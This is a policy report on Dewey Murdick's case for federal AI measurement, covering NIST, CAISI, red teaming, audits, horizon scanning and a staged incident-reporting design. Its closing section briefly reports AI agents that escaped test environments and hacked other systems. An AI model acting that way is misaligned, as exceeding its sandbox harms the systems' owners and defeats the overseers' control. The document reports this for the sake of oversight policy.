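# Dewey Murdick's case for US government capacity to measure and evaluate AI

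## Who Dewey Murdick is and which federal bodies measure AI

Dewey Murdick is a policy researcher at Georgetown University. Between 2023 and 2025, as executive director of the university's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), he argued that the US government cannot govern artificial intelligence (AI) well unless it can find out for itself what AI systems do, what harm they cause and where the technology is going. He thought agencies could start building that capacity at once, mostly with powers they already had, without waiting for Congress to pass one large AI law.

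### A career in analytics

Murdick trained as a physicist and has a doctorate in engineering physics from the University of Virginia. His later jobs dealt more with data about science than with physics. He co-founded an office in anticipatory intelligence, which tries to forecast events and technical developments, at the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds risky research for the US intelligence agencies. At the Department of Homeland Security he was Chief Analytics Officer and Deputy Chief Scientist and, according to CSET, played a key role in overseeing the department's research and development portfolio. He was then Director of Science Analytics at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, where he led the development of metrics and the machine-learning work behind products for scientists.

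Murdick joined CSET as its founding Director of Data Science. The centre opened in 2019 as part of Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service. It gives officials analysis of how new technologies affect security, but has no official powers. Much of its early work was measurement, including a Map of Science that organises the world's research literature to show which topics are growing, a study of AI patents by country and field, and a pilot project called Foretell that collected crowd forecasts on technology and security policy.

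Murdick became head of CSET in 2021 and ran it for "nearly five years" (CSET, 2025), with a staff of about 60 (Georgetown University, *Dewey Murdick*). Helen Toner, who had helped found the centre, replaced him on 2 September 2025 (CSET, *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*, 2025). Murdick stayed at Georgetown as a Professor of the Practice and Senior Fellow, and now leads research into how students can work with AI and still think critically.

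Murdick had spent years counting papers, patents, grants and people to tell governments what developments to expect, and his first big proposal to Congress was to expand this kind of work. In May 2022 he urged the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence to support an independent analytic body with hundreds of federal and regional analysts, who would track science and technology and, as CSET summarised it, flag unwanted technology transfers in real time. AI was one of several technologies in that plan. When Senator Maggie Hassan introduced him at a hearing sixteen months later, she highlighted the Homeland Security posts and the IARPA office, according to the transcript in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Advanced Technology* (2023). His background gave him unusual authority on how a government might monitor a whole field of research, but less direct experience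 of testing individual AI models, for which the main federal expertise lay elsewhere.

### NIST

The federal job of measuring AI lay chiefly with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. Congress established it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and it is still the country's measurement laboratory. Its scientists work out how to measure things reliably, publish the methods, and help industry agree on technical standards. Elham Tabassi, then head of NIST's trustworthy AI programme, called it a "non-regulatory agency" in *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, her testimony to two House subcommittees in autumn 2023. That means NIST cannot order a company to submit a product for testing, fine the company for a bad result or keep the product off the market. It depends on companies, universities and other agencies choosing to work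 with it.

NIST evaluates systems, which means testing them to find out what they can do, how reliably, and with what risks. For example, some phones unlock when the camera recognises the owner's face. To test the recognition software, an evaluator runs it on thousands of pairs of photographs, some showing one person twice and some showing two different people. The evaluator knows the right answer for every pair, and so can count how often the software matches a stranger to the owner and how often it fails to match two photographs of the owner. NIST began measuring fingerprint systems in the 1960s and has since added faces, irises and voices.

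Tests like these can greatly benefit people who have never heard of them. Tabassi cited a 2010 NIST study of the agency's Text Retrieval Conference, a series of trials for search software. The study estimated that without those trials, American internet users would have spent an extra 3.5 billion hours on search engines between 1999 and 2009. The estimate deserves some caution because NIST was assessing its own usefulness, but the benefit is plausible because developers who can compare their results on a shared test learn quickly which methods work.

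Tabassi told the subcommittees that the tolerance for error falls as the possible harm rises, and that accuracy alone cannot show whether a deployment is warranted. A phone that fails to recognise its owner only makes the owner type a passcode, but a bystander whom police software matches to a suspect may spend a night in a cell. Chatbots are also hard to evaluate, since people can ask them almost anything and many requests have no answer key. Tabassi described NIST's efforts as vital but "only a small" portion of the research that testing trustworthy AI would require. She was the official in charge, speaking a few months after Murdick first put his case to the House, and her assessment is fairly good evidence that he was describing a real gap.

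NIST's best-known AI document is the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organisations that build or use AI. NIST released it in January 2023, after Congress asked for one in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The framework divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For example, a hospital thinking of buying software that flags suspicious X-rays could decide which staff answer for the software (govern), write down whom a mistake could hurt and how (map), test the software on scans from its own patients (measure), and then choose whether to restrict it, fix it or send it back (manage). The framework also lists the traits of a trustworthy system, which include being reliable, safe, secure, explainable and fair, with harmful bias under control.

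The framework is voluntary, so the hospital and the company that sells the software can ignore it without penalty. NIST wrote it for every sector and every type of AI, which makes it easy to adopt but leaves hard choices, such as how many missed tumours are too many, to the user.

### The AI Safety Institute and its later names

When Murdick testified in June and September 2023, the government had this framework and NIST's older testing programmes, but no office whose main job was to examine the most advanced AI models. President Biden established such an office, the AI Safety Institute, within NIST in November 2023, according to NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described its task as understanding and defining the risks of AI systems and offering guidance on reducing them.

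The Trump administration kept the office but changed its name and emphasis. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025). Lutnick wanted more attention to the potential of commercial AI, though Nextgov reported that the staff would keep evaluating systems for safety and vulnerabilities. The same month, NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that CAISI would stay within NIST and be industry's main government contact for testing and joint research.

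A cabinet secretary could do this by announcement because the office had no statute of its own. Congress was still working on one a year later. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Murdick wanted a lasting federal capacity to measure AI, and an office created on one administration's authority is a weak basis for that because the next administration can redirect or close it.

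The office that was first called the AI Safety Institute, and then CAISI from 2025, has since been renamed CAISSI. Roll Call still used CAISI in June 2026, but by 28 October the acronym was CAISSI, as in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), a report on a new test of chemistry risks. NIST used CAISSI in November, when it asked for public comment on a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The "SI" presumably stands for super intelligence, which is now the heading of NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), first put up in 2017 and last edited on 30 September 2026.

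### Red teaming, audits and horizon scanning

NIST's traditional style of evaluation works best when testers know beforehand what to look for. In an autumn 2023 CSET blog post, *Exploring the Frontier of AI Safety and Governance*, Murdick illustrated this limitation by comparing AI models to gardens that may have snakes in them. Standard tests can find known venomous species, and software can run many of these tests cheaply, but this approach "will miss some snakes". Finding a new species takes people, time and money, and he admitted that nobody yet knew how to do it systematically.

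Red teaming is one way to look for the unknown ones. Testers deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. Many office workers have experienced a simple version, in which the company's security staff send a fake email with an urgent request and a dubious link to see who clicks. With a chatbot, testers might spend days trying to get instructions for a weapon that the developer has trained it to withhold. The term comes from cybersecurity, and Jessica Ji warned in a post for CSET that people use it so inconsistently that policymakers who want to require testing can be misled. A law that only told companies to red-team their models could leave unclear whether they had to arrange a month of attacks by experts or just spend an afternoon typing in offensive questions.

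A company's own employees can do red teaming, but only a body independent of the developer can do a third-party audit, which examines the system or the developer itself. Similarly, an outside accountant checks a firm's books so that investors don't have to rely on the finance director. In his blog post, Murdick suggested third-party audits for models whose new capabilities meet set risk criteria. He thought they were especially useful where a powerful model is a trade secret and outsiders have no other way to examine it.

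Horizon scanning is the continuous monitoring of research, investment and talent across a whole field to notice new capabilities early. Public health laboratories do something similar when they test sewage for viruses, since a rise in virus levels can warn a city of an outbreak before patients reach hospital. In technology, the samples would be publications, patents, funding decisions and the jobs that graduates take. Murdick knew this work from IARPA and from CSET's data team. It can reveal that many groups have started to build a certain kind of system, but not whether any of those systems is safe. For harm that appears once a product is in use, he wanted incident reporting, in which companies and others would use a common format to describe what went wrong.

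### Regulators and the Loper Bright decision

Measurement changes what companies do only if somebody can act on the results. In the United States, that power usually belongs to agencies that each oversee one part of the economy, rather than to NIST. The Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, including those that run on AI; the Federal Aviation Administration does the same for aircraft; and the Federal Trade Commission pursues companies that deceive consumers. Policy writers call the powers these agencies hold under current law "existing authorities." Congress wrote many of these laws decades before modern AI, and it is often unclear whether they cover a given AI product.

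That uncertainty has mattered more since 28 June 2024, when the Supreme Court overruled the Chevron doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Under that doctrine, which dated from 1984, judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges now decide for themselves what such a law means, so an agency that applies an old statute to AI can no longer count on a court to accept its reading.

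### The main texts

Murdick made his case in six main texts over 22 months. He is the sole author of the two testimonies and wrote each of the other four texts with a co-author.

- 22 June 2023: Murdick (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick*, addressed the House Committee on Science, Space and Technology at a hearing on AI innovation and the national interest.
- 19 September 2023: Murdick (2023), in *Written testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick*, addressed Senator Hassan's subcommittee on emerging threats at a hearing on advanced technology and national security. He also spoke and took questions there, alongside Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation.
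- Between 19 September and 26 October 2023: Murdick and Tessa Baker wrote CSET's *Steering Through Uncertain Waters*, a blog post with eight recommendations, because senators at the September hearing had asked for a plan they could act on. The later date is that of the newsletter in which CSET (2023) listed the post.
- July 2024: Owen J. Daniels, a CSET colleague, and Murdick wrote CSET's *Enabling Principles for AI Governance*, a research brief.
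- 11 July 2024: Murdick and Daniels responded to *Loper Bright* in an op-ed on the death of the Chevron doctrine, under the byline page Fortune's *Dewey Murdick*.
- 28 April 2025: Murdick and Miriam Vogel, who heads the nonprofit EqualAI, published a second op-ed in Fortune, on the case for an AI equivalent of the aviation "black box".

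## Murdick's argument that the government must be able to measure AI itself

Murdick never set his case out as a formal argument, but the pieces in his testimony and co-authored texts fit together roughly as follows:

1. The government wants three things from AI policy: faster American innovation, slower progress by rivals in crucial areas, and safe products for users. A policy that helps with one can hurt another.
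2. Companies and rival governments adapt to every policy, so officials cannot work out all its effects in advance.
3. Officials therefore have to observe the effects, and to do that they must know what AI systems do and where the technology is heading.
4. Developers know the most about their own systems, but they have money riding on the answers.
5. So the government needs people and methods of its own to find out.

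Most of this argument comes from Murdick's June 2023 House testimony. The point about developers' interests comes from the brief he wrote with Owen Daniels a year later. Murdick told the Senate that the government should take small steps, check the results and then take the next ones. Officials therefore need not wait for perfect data, but this approach only works if somebody can see the results.

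### Three goals that conflict

In his House testimony, Murdick called the goals "run faster", "tech protect" and "consumer safety". His main example of a conflict between them was export controls on advanced chips. The United States restricts sales of these chips to slow AI progress in rival countries, above all China. But foreign customers help pay for the next generation of American chips, so the controls could also give US companies less reason to develop those chips. Murdick then asked whether anyone knew if the controls had slowed rival countries at all.

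He wanted officials to check whether the controls were cutting off rivals' access, whether they were making US companies less competitive, and whether workarounds were slowing AI innovation overall. That would require tracing where restricted chips end up, following chipmakers' sales and research budgets, and testing what Chinese models can do.

Murdick wrote of the ability to evaluate policies, "As of now, we don't have this comprehensive capability in the U.S. government." Evaluating policies is not the same as evaluating AI models, but measuring AI is a large part of evaluating AI policy. Officials can hardly judge a safety rule without testing whether products have become safer, or an export control without knowing how good the rival's systems are.

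Murdick cited satellites as a precedent when he answered questions at the same hearing (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He said that after the US government restricted satellite dealings with China, American makers lost ground, while Japanese and European companies developed satellites that fell outside the American rules and gained market share.

Gregory Allen's Senate testimony supports Murdick's claim that the government lacks capacity. According to the transcript from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, he said that one Chinese memory-chip company had reportedly kept 800 people working full time for more than two years to replace American technology. He said the entire US export control agency had 300 people and that its budget was set to fall after inflation. Allen ranked the chip controls among the Biden administration's two most important foreign policy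 decisions of 2022, but thought the government was losing its ability to tell where such controls would work.

Even with better data, a well-staffed office could only estimate the effect of the controls, and its estimate could be wrong, because nobody can observe how fast Chinese AI would have advanced without them. Murdick has already formed a view without such an office. In *The death of the Chevron doctrine complicates U.S. policymakers’ efforts*, Murdick and Daniels (2024) wrote that chip restrictions and limits on outbound investment "may only temporarily slow China's progress". They were sensible to hedge, but they gave no figures for the slowdown.

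### Testing AI before release

Murdick described testing as a spectrum. Clinical trials are at one end, where a drug company has to show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. Ordinary software is at the other, where companies often release products without thorough testing and fix them later. "Right now we're at one extreme end," he told the House, and he complained that user licence agreements free companies from responsibility when their software goes wrong. He did not say how much closer to clinical trials AI testing should be. The answer surely depends on the product, since a trial lasting years would be unreasonable for a program that suggests recipes but much less so for one that suggests insulin doses.

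The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a drug's formula stays the same, while developers keep changing AI systems and customers use them in situations that the testers never tried. In their July 2024 brief for CSET, Daniels and Murdick wanted rigorous testing before deployment and again with each update, and warned that a system can still fail in conditions unlike those of the test. Their medical example was the pacemaker, which the Food and Drug Administration evaluates continuously. They suggested that regulators could similarly require developers to have certain AI systems retested and recertified after improving the underlying models.

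Daniels and Murdick thought the science of measuring AI was still at an early stage, so they asked for investment in basic research and in standard methods and tool kits that both developers and regulators could use. Without standard methods, two companies that sell software for screening job applicants could both truthfully report that it treats men and women equally, even if one compared how many men and women the software passed and the other compared how often it wrongly rejected good candidates. An employer couldn't tell from those reports which product was fairer. Jeff Alstott of RAND had similarly told the Senate in September 2023 that the science of assessing powerful AI for dangerous capabilities was in its infancy.

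Murdick made his most concrete proposal for NIST in autumn 2023, in the post he wrote with Tessa Baker for CSET. They noted that many leading technology companies had set up red teams, but that each was probably testing to its own standard. They wanted Congress to direct NIST to convene a task force of companies, civil society groups and government agencies, which would write minimum standards for high-risk AI systems in areas like healthcare, employment, education and law enforcement. NIST would work with agencies that know particular fields, such as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against workplace discrimination.

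Murdick and Baker offered two ways to give the standards force. Companies that failed to comply could face penalties, or companies that certified their compliance could receive limited protection from lawsuits. A weak standard backed by penalties would do little good, but it would leave an injured person free to sue. A liability shield could make that person worse off if the standard were weak, because the company could use its certificate as a defense. Murdick and Baker admitted that CSET had done little research on software liability, and they did not say which option they preferred.

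Murdick and Baker's plan was also milder than what Alstott had recommended to the same senators. He wanted independent assessments of the most powerful models before, during and after training, with the power to hold back any that were not safe enough, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches. Murdick and Baker's task force would have dealt with risky uses of AI, whether or not the model behind them was especially advanced.

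### Murdick's remarks on NIST and the AI Safety Institute

Murdick said very little in public about the AI Safety Institute. Three of his six main texts predate it, and only one of the other three, the July 2024 brief, names it. Daniels and Murdick called it "a promising step in this direction", meaning towards better methods for measuring AI, but added that it "may currently lack sufficient resourcing" for the tasks that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and other policy guidance had given it. They did not estimate how much money or how many staff it needed. This one co-written sentence shows that Murdick approved of the institute and worried about its resources, but little more.

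Murdick also said little about NIST in his early remarks. In his written House testimony, he gave the agency only one job, drawing up a framework of the roles and skills in AI work. At the hearing, Representative Brian Babin asked him directly about NIST's role in AI innovation. Hendrix recorded that Murdick talked about investment in computing, data and talent, then about satellites and the need to monitor policies, but did not address NIST. Another witness, RAND's president Jason Matheny, asked Congress to ensure that NIST had the resources to continue its work on AI risk.

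Murdick and Daniels made a more specific suggestion in July 2024, after the task force proposal, that companies could report AI incidents to a "neutral body" such as NIST. Murdick's press comments add little. CSET's *Playbook* (2023) records that he spoke to Politico about the coming executive order on 30 October 2023, but it does not quote him.

In February 2024, CSET sent NIST formal comments on the agency's tasks under the order, with Mina Narayanan as the main contact. *Comment on NIST RFI Related to the Executive Order Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (CSET, 2024) covers red teaming and the criteria for defining an incident, among other topics. Murdick ran the centre at the time, but the comments were submitted in its name rather than his.

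### Horizon scanning

Incident reports and tests deal with systems that already exist. To learn about new technology early, Murdick and Baker wanted a National Science and Technology Analytic Capability, which would serve the government as an early-warning system. In his Senate testimony, Murdick explained what analysts could learn from public information alone:

- who has the knowledge and skills to change a field
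- which problems rival countries are paying people to solve
- where people are applying new technologies in risky ways, such as AI in genetics
- which subjects attract talent, and where those people go to work
- where supply chains have weak points that threaten the United States or that it could use against others

He and Daniels later suggested a technical monitoring centre that would use public ("open-source") information. Intelligence agencies could combine its findings with their secret sources and watch for technology that strengthens foreign militaries. Other agencies could focus on the economy and society.

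Governments often handle this problem with a list of critical technologies. Murdick and Baker wrote that such lists "will not work" if agencies update them once a year, rely only on experts to fill them, and each keep their own. They did not argue this at length, but a yearly list can be months out of date, experts tend to name the fields they know, and agencies with separate lists can all leave out something important. Allen gave the Senate an example from biology. The government controls access to anthrax because it is on a list, but AI could help someone design a new pathogen that no list includes.

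In place of fixed lists, Murdick and Baker proposed that analysts keep asking the same four screening questions:

1. Which new research areas are advancing most rapidly?
2. Which new applications are people actually putting into use, and on a large enough scale to matter?
3. In which places and sectors is this happening?
4. Could it significantly affect national security, economic competitiveness or the well-being of society?

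If something passed this screen, officials would ask whether they had the plans, powers and tools to deal with it, and whether they could adapt them as the situation changed. The procedure is sensible, but it would not entirely replace lists. A company that exports chips has to know whether the law covers its product, and "advancing rapidly" is too vague to settle that. The questions are more useful for deciding what belongs on a list, and when.

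Representative Frank Lucas, who chaired the House committee, cited a Stanford University ranking of universities by the number of AI papers they published. Nine of the top ten were in China, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology came tenth. Murdick replied that papers are a good place to start because they are easy to count, but that analysts should also look at patents, investment, numbers of skilled people and job advertisements. He said they should also adjust for population. China had about 4.25 times as many people as the United States in 2021, so if it published three times as many papers, Americans would still be publishing more per person.

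The adjustment helps show which country produces more research per person, but a large country can use its whole output, and a rival has to contend with all of it. A count of papers also doesn't show whether anyone is using the research, which is the second screening question.

Daniels and Murdick's brief used a different measure, the computing power that developers use to train large models. They cited CSET research suggesting that growth in computing power was slowing, and concluded that future advances might come from better algorithms or data processing. Matheny had proposed that companies report any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Such a rule could miss an equally capable model if a better algorithm let a developer build it with a tenth of the computing.

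For distant technologies, such as quantum computers that can break today's encryption, Murdick suggested that analysts identify in advance which stages of development would make dangerous uses possible. They would publish this analysis where they could so that others could criticise it. Officials would then have some idea of when to act, even if nobody could give them a date.

### Staff who can check the companies' work

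All this requires government staff who understand AI. Daniels and Murdick tied the need for staff to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. They wanted companies to advise Congress and help with enforcement, because companies employ many of the experts and often see new risks first. But companies also want rules that protect their position in the market. An agency that can't run its own tests has to trust the companies' results, and the largest developers could then shape the standards to suit their models and keep out competitors.

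Daniels and Murdick thought that avoiding capture would probably take a large, skilled government workforce to assess risks, run tests and analyse the results, which they admitted would be "both difficult to attain and costly". Making companies responsible for their own testing would cost less but carry a greater risk of capture. They left the choice to lawmakers. If Congress wanted to eliminate a certain risk, it might find a government-first approach worth the money, but if it only wanted to reduce the risk, it might care less about capture. They also urged lawmakers to estimate the labour each approach would need, but gave no estimate themselves.

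Allen's experience suggests that money alone would not be enough. He had been director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which had permission for a staff of 100. He told the Senate that the military personnel assigned to the center did not always know much about AI, and that the government had no crash course to send them on.

To recruit more widely, Murdick and Baker wanted federal agencies to consider skills, technical certificates and two-year college degrees for jobs that normally require a bachelor's degree. That would help most with cybersecurity and IT posts, and would probably do less to find the few specialists who can design tests for the most advanced models. But Murdick told senators that good cybersecurity work often depends on practical people without doctorates, and the same may be true of red teaming. He also wanted permanent expertise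 in core government functions, so that the work did not depend only on political appointees who leave after a few years.

Murdick asked the Senate to strengthen auditors inside and outside government, including those at private companies, civil society groups and the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress.

### Who should do the measuring

Murdick kept asking for better information about AI, but his view of who should collect it and act on it changed. In June 2023, when licences for AI software were a common proposal, he told the House that licensing might require new powers for existing agencies or even a new, semi-independent body. This body could check how agencies use and oversee AI, respond first to problems and refer them to the right place, and cover gaps between regulators. He never fully endorsed the idea. Before the government created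 such a body, he wanted to know who would pay for it, how long it would take to set up and how to stop big companies from capturing it.

Murdick had treated the new agency as a longer-term option from the start, and in September he gave it the same three jobs. But he now put the use of agencies' existing powers first, as near-term work, and asked for a catalogue of those powers. The White House budget office had made a similar request in November 2020, giving agencies until May 2021 to list the laws that let them regulate AI. Murdick and Baker were not aware of any result. When Senator Mitt Romney asked whether to put one agency in charge, Murdick warned that a new organisation makes mistakes if it gets too much money at once and can't do its job if its budget never grows. He favoured funding in stages, with clear targets.

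In July 2024, Daniels and Murdick argued for using existing authorities because this was quicker and would avoid disputes between old and new agencies, although they thought AI would probably need some new regulations too. A separate CSET report, *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, supported the same approach for the near term and outlined how to find the relevant powers. In their Fortune op-ed on *Loper Bright*, Murdick and Daniels went further and told agencies to use existing authorities "rather than pursuing new regulations". The Supreme Court's decision had just made it harder for agencies to defend their readings of existing laws. Murdick and Daniels accepted that the decision would raise questions about what agencies' existing powers covered, and that agencies lacked staff, expertise and testing facilities.

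The emphasis changed again in April 2025. In *AI needs the equivalent of the ‘black box’ in aviation*, Murdick and Vogel (2025) called for collaboration between government and industry, and suggested tax incentives, shared information about threats, and safe harbours, which protect companies that come forward from some legal consequences. They did not name NIST or the AI Safety Institute. This may reflect the op-ed's context rather than a loss of interest in federal testing on Murdick's part. Its subject was AI literacy and incident reporting, his co-author led a nonprofit that helps companies manage AI, and they were addressing a new administration, whose first-term orders on AI they praised. In its 2025 recommendations for the administration's AI Action Plan, CSET still urged the government to empower federal bodies to lead evaluation science, set authoritative benchmarks and rigorously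 evaluate export controls, though these were the institution's recommendations, not Murdick's personally.

Collaborating with companies is cheaper and easier to start than a large federal workforce, and companies hold information the government needs. But it fits poorly with Murdick's earlier warning about capture. If companies decide what to share, the government still needs a way to check whether they have withheld the most damaging information.

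## The incident reporting system Murdick proposes

Murdick worked out incident reporting in more detail than any other part of his case. It began as a single line in his House testimony of June 2023, in a short list of ways for the government to get better information. He said there only that some reporting should be voluntary and some required, and he repeated the line almost word for word in his written Senate testimony that September.

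Murdick gave incident reporting more weight when he spoke to the senators. When Mitt Romney asked how the country could get from having no safeguards to having good ones, Murdick put information gathering first. He said that evidence of harm helps prompt action and that "every day we delay is less information we have", according to the transcript from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. He and Tessa Baker then made incident reporting the first recommendation in their follow-up post for CSET, which contains the full design.

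### What counts as an incident

Murdick and Baker wrote that Senator James Lankford had noted at the hearing that definitions matter, and that an AI harm incident is hard to define. The transcript differs slightly. Lankford asked the witnesses to define "responsible AI" because Congress would eventually have to write limits into law. Jeff Alstott answered that the phrase was like "responsible rocket ships". He said the Federal Aviation Administration doesn't test whether a launch is responsible, but only approves launches that point away from people's houses. Murdick later added that the best companion question is what you are trying to accomplish. Nobody defined an incident, but Alstott's advice to name the specific harm is a good starting point for a definition.

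Murdick and Baker took their definition of AI harm from earlier CSET research. It covers cases where someone or something was harmed, or could have been, as a direct result of how an AI system behaved. If a bank's fraud-detection software wrongly freezes a customer's account and her rent payment fails, that counts. Whether it covers a swindler who uses a chatbot to write better letters is less clear, since the chatbot did what he asked and he caused the loss. Daniels and Murdick later mentioned fraud with faked images and videos as a harm that AI can cause, so they probably wanted to count such cases.

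Almost any AI mistake could harm someone, so Murdick and Baker proposed requiring reports only when actual harm or a near miss, involving people or property, passes some threshold. They gave an AI system that jams a printer and shreds a piece of paper as an example of something too minor to report. They gave no figures for the threshold, which would depend on how severe the harm was, how many people it affected and how often it happened. A payroll program that underpays one worker by five dollars might fall below it, but the same error in a million paychecks might not.

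The figures matter because companies take advantage of vague rules. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and described how carmakers avoided handing over documents about defects when the requirements were unclear. One carmaker denied that a problem affected safety and later recalled cars for it. Wei and Heim also cited research on state laws that exempted thefts of encrypted data from reporting. Companies used the exemption even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

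Near misses are the hardest incidents to set a threshold for, because there is no damage to measure. Someone has to judge how bad the event could have been, and a company will tend to understate the severity of its own near misses. But leaving them out would lose most of the evidence. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cited, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm.

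### From a working group to a legal duty

Murdick and Baker's plan would build the system in stages:

1. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the White House, leads a working group of agencies with oversight powers.
2. The group decides which events qualify and what a report must contain. It creates a common data format and an online portal, and settles what happens after a report arrives, such as an investigation or a warning to other agencies.
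3. Agencies that already manage risk, such as the FAA and the Securities and Exchange Commission, try out the tools with help from NIST. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from press reports, provides baseline data.
4. Congress makes reporting mandatory for firms doing business in the United States. Agencies write the duty into their own rules, and the government adds it to federal contracts and grants.
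5. Officials review the requirements regularly, perhaps every six months, especially at the beginning.

Under Murdick's proposal, a company that sells X-ray-reading software and a driverless car company would report to different agencies in the same format. If both systems had failed just after a software update, an analyst could notice the pattern that each agency might miss on its own.

Trials before the mandate are sensible because agencies can fix a confusing form more easily before thousands of companies have to use it. Agencies would learn less about whether companies will report embarrassing failures, since a company in a voluntary trial can leave those out. The six-month reviews can also make reports harder to compare over time. If officials lower the reporting threshold in July, the number of reports will probably rise in August even if AI has become no more dangerous. Officials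 could limit this problem by keeping a few core questions unchanged.

### Four classes of harm and three channels

In their July 2024 brief for CSET, Daniels and Murdick sorted AI harms into four classes:

- Demonstrated harms have already happened, such as a wrongful arrest after a false face match.
- Probable harms come from known risks in systems already in use. For example, if a chatbot sometimes invents medicine doses, somebody will probably take one.
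- Implied harms are those that studies of deployed systems could uncover, as when researchers discover that a sticker on a road sign confuses a car's software.
- Speculative harms include existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival.

Incident reports are the best evidence of demonstrated harms, and near misses can show which probable harms are close to happening. Identifying implied and speculative harms depends more on evaluation and horizon scanning. Daniels and Murdick suggested starting a new reporting system with deaths, major property damage and child safety, because these harms are tangible and "shift political will".

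Daniels and Murdick wanted reports to arrive through three channels. Companies would have to report some incidents and could volunteer others, and members of the public could report what had happened to them. Their CSET colleagues Dixon and Frase (2024) had set out this arrangement four months earlier in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, which compared reporting in healthcare, transport and cybersecurity. Daniels and Murdick thought that federal agencies with clear regulatory roles and some distance from AI developers would probably need to oversee the mandatory and voluntary reports. The public's reports could go to a government complaints system, a nonprofit or even a news outlet. Military and intelligence incidents would stay out of the public system. A separate, secure channel could take other sensitive reports, such as a detailed account of how someone used a chatbot to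 plan a poisoning, which could help others do the same.

The public channel needs links to the companies. Wei and Heim cited a European poll in which 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, and only 10% told a government agency. People who get dangerous advice from a chatbot will probably do the same, so the government would miss most complaints unless companies passed the serious ones on.

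Murdick and Daniels suggested NIST as a neutral recipient. In their Fortune op-ed that July, they also proposed a "thoughtful phased amnesty system" for companies that report themselves, but they did not describe the phases. One possibility is to waive fines for anything reported in the first year and only reduce them after that. An agency can promise not to impose its own fines, but it would take a law to stop an injured customer from suing.

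### The comparison with aviation

In April 2025, Murdick and Vogel called for an AI equivalent of the "black box", the data recorder that helps investigators work out why an aircraft crashed. They wanted mandatory reports for high-risk incidents and a confidential system for voluntary reports that would not lead to punishment. They also proposed safe harbours and tax incentives to encourage companies to take part.

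In July 2024, Murdick and Daniels argued that mandatory reporting could discourage risky practices. Murdick and Vogel later put more emphasis on what companies would gain, such as better products and fewer costly mistakes, but they kept mandatory reporting in the proposal.

A recorder is practical for some AI systems. A driverless car can save its camera footage and the software's decisions, and a chatbot company can save the conversation and the model version. Dixon and Frase also suggested recording a system's surroundings or a snapshot of its technical data, though they warned that companies would worry about security and trade secrets. Saving chatbot conversations also raises privacy concerns, because users may have shared things they have told nobody else.

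Interpreting the recording is much harder. Air accident investigators can compare a flight recording with decades of knowledge about how engines, instruments and crews fail, but Wei and Heim found that AI researchers had not yet agreed on how to classify or investigate incidents. A saved conversation might prove that a chatbot told a woman to stop taking her heart medicine, but not why it did so or whether the next version will do the same.

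Aviation also has a body that investigates accidents, the National Transportation Safety Board. It cannot regulate airlines, which makes companies more willing to cooperate. Dixon and Frase recommended a similar independent agency for AI. Murdick did not specify in his own texts who would investigate. This is a serious gap in the comparison, because a black box is of little use without someone qualified to interpret its data.

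The voluntary side of aviation reporting relies on a similar separation. Pilots, mechanics and others send reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes their names, and the FAA generally cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. Under Daniels and Murdick's brief, regulators would oversee voluntary reports, which would remove part of the reason people trust the aviation system. The op-ed suggests NIST, which is closer to the aviation model because NIST is not a regulator.

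But a neutral recipient may not be enough to make voluntary reporting work. NASA runs a similar system for railways, and Wei and Heim reported that only 23 of about 800 US railway companies had joined it. They doubted that a voluntary system for AI would do much better, because developers compete fiercely and guard their technical data, and the industry has almost no unions, which help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes. These are good reasons to keep Murdick's mandatory channel, whatever happens to the voluntary one.

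### Two cases from 2026

Both cases are useful tests of Murdick's criteria, though he did not comment on either. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, Fortune reported that month in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions.

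The event fits Murdick and Baker's definition because the cars' own driving created the danger. It would be a potentially severe near miss, since a car in a closed lane can kill a road worker. The scale and frequency criteria also favour a report, because several cars made the mistake and the company was giving more than half a million rides a week. The Department of Transportation would be the obvious recipient, as it already oversees vehicle safety. Since 2021 its highway safety agency has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. That order could miss events that don't involve a crash, so Murdick and Baker's near-miss rule would extend reporting even in this well-regulated field.

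The other case concerns AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, according to a December 2026 Reuters account of a Bloomberg report. This also fits the definition, because the agents' behaviour directly affected the owners of those systems. It is less certain to pass the threshold. An agent that enters a computer without damaging anything causes little measurable harm, but the potential harm could be great and more than one developer has had the problem.

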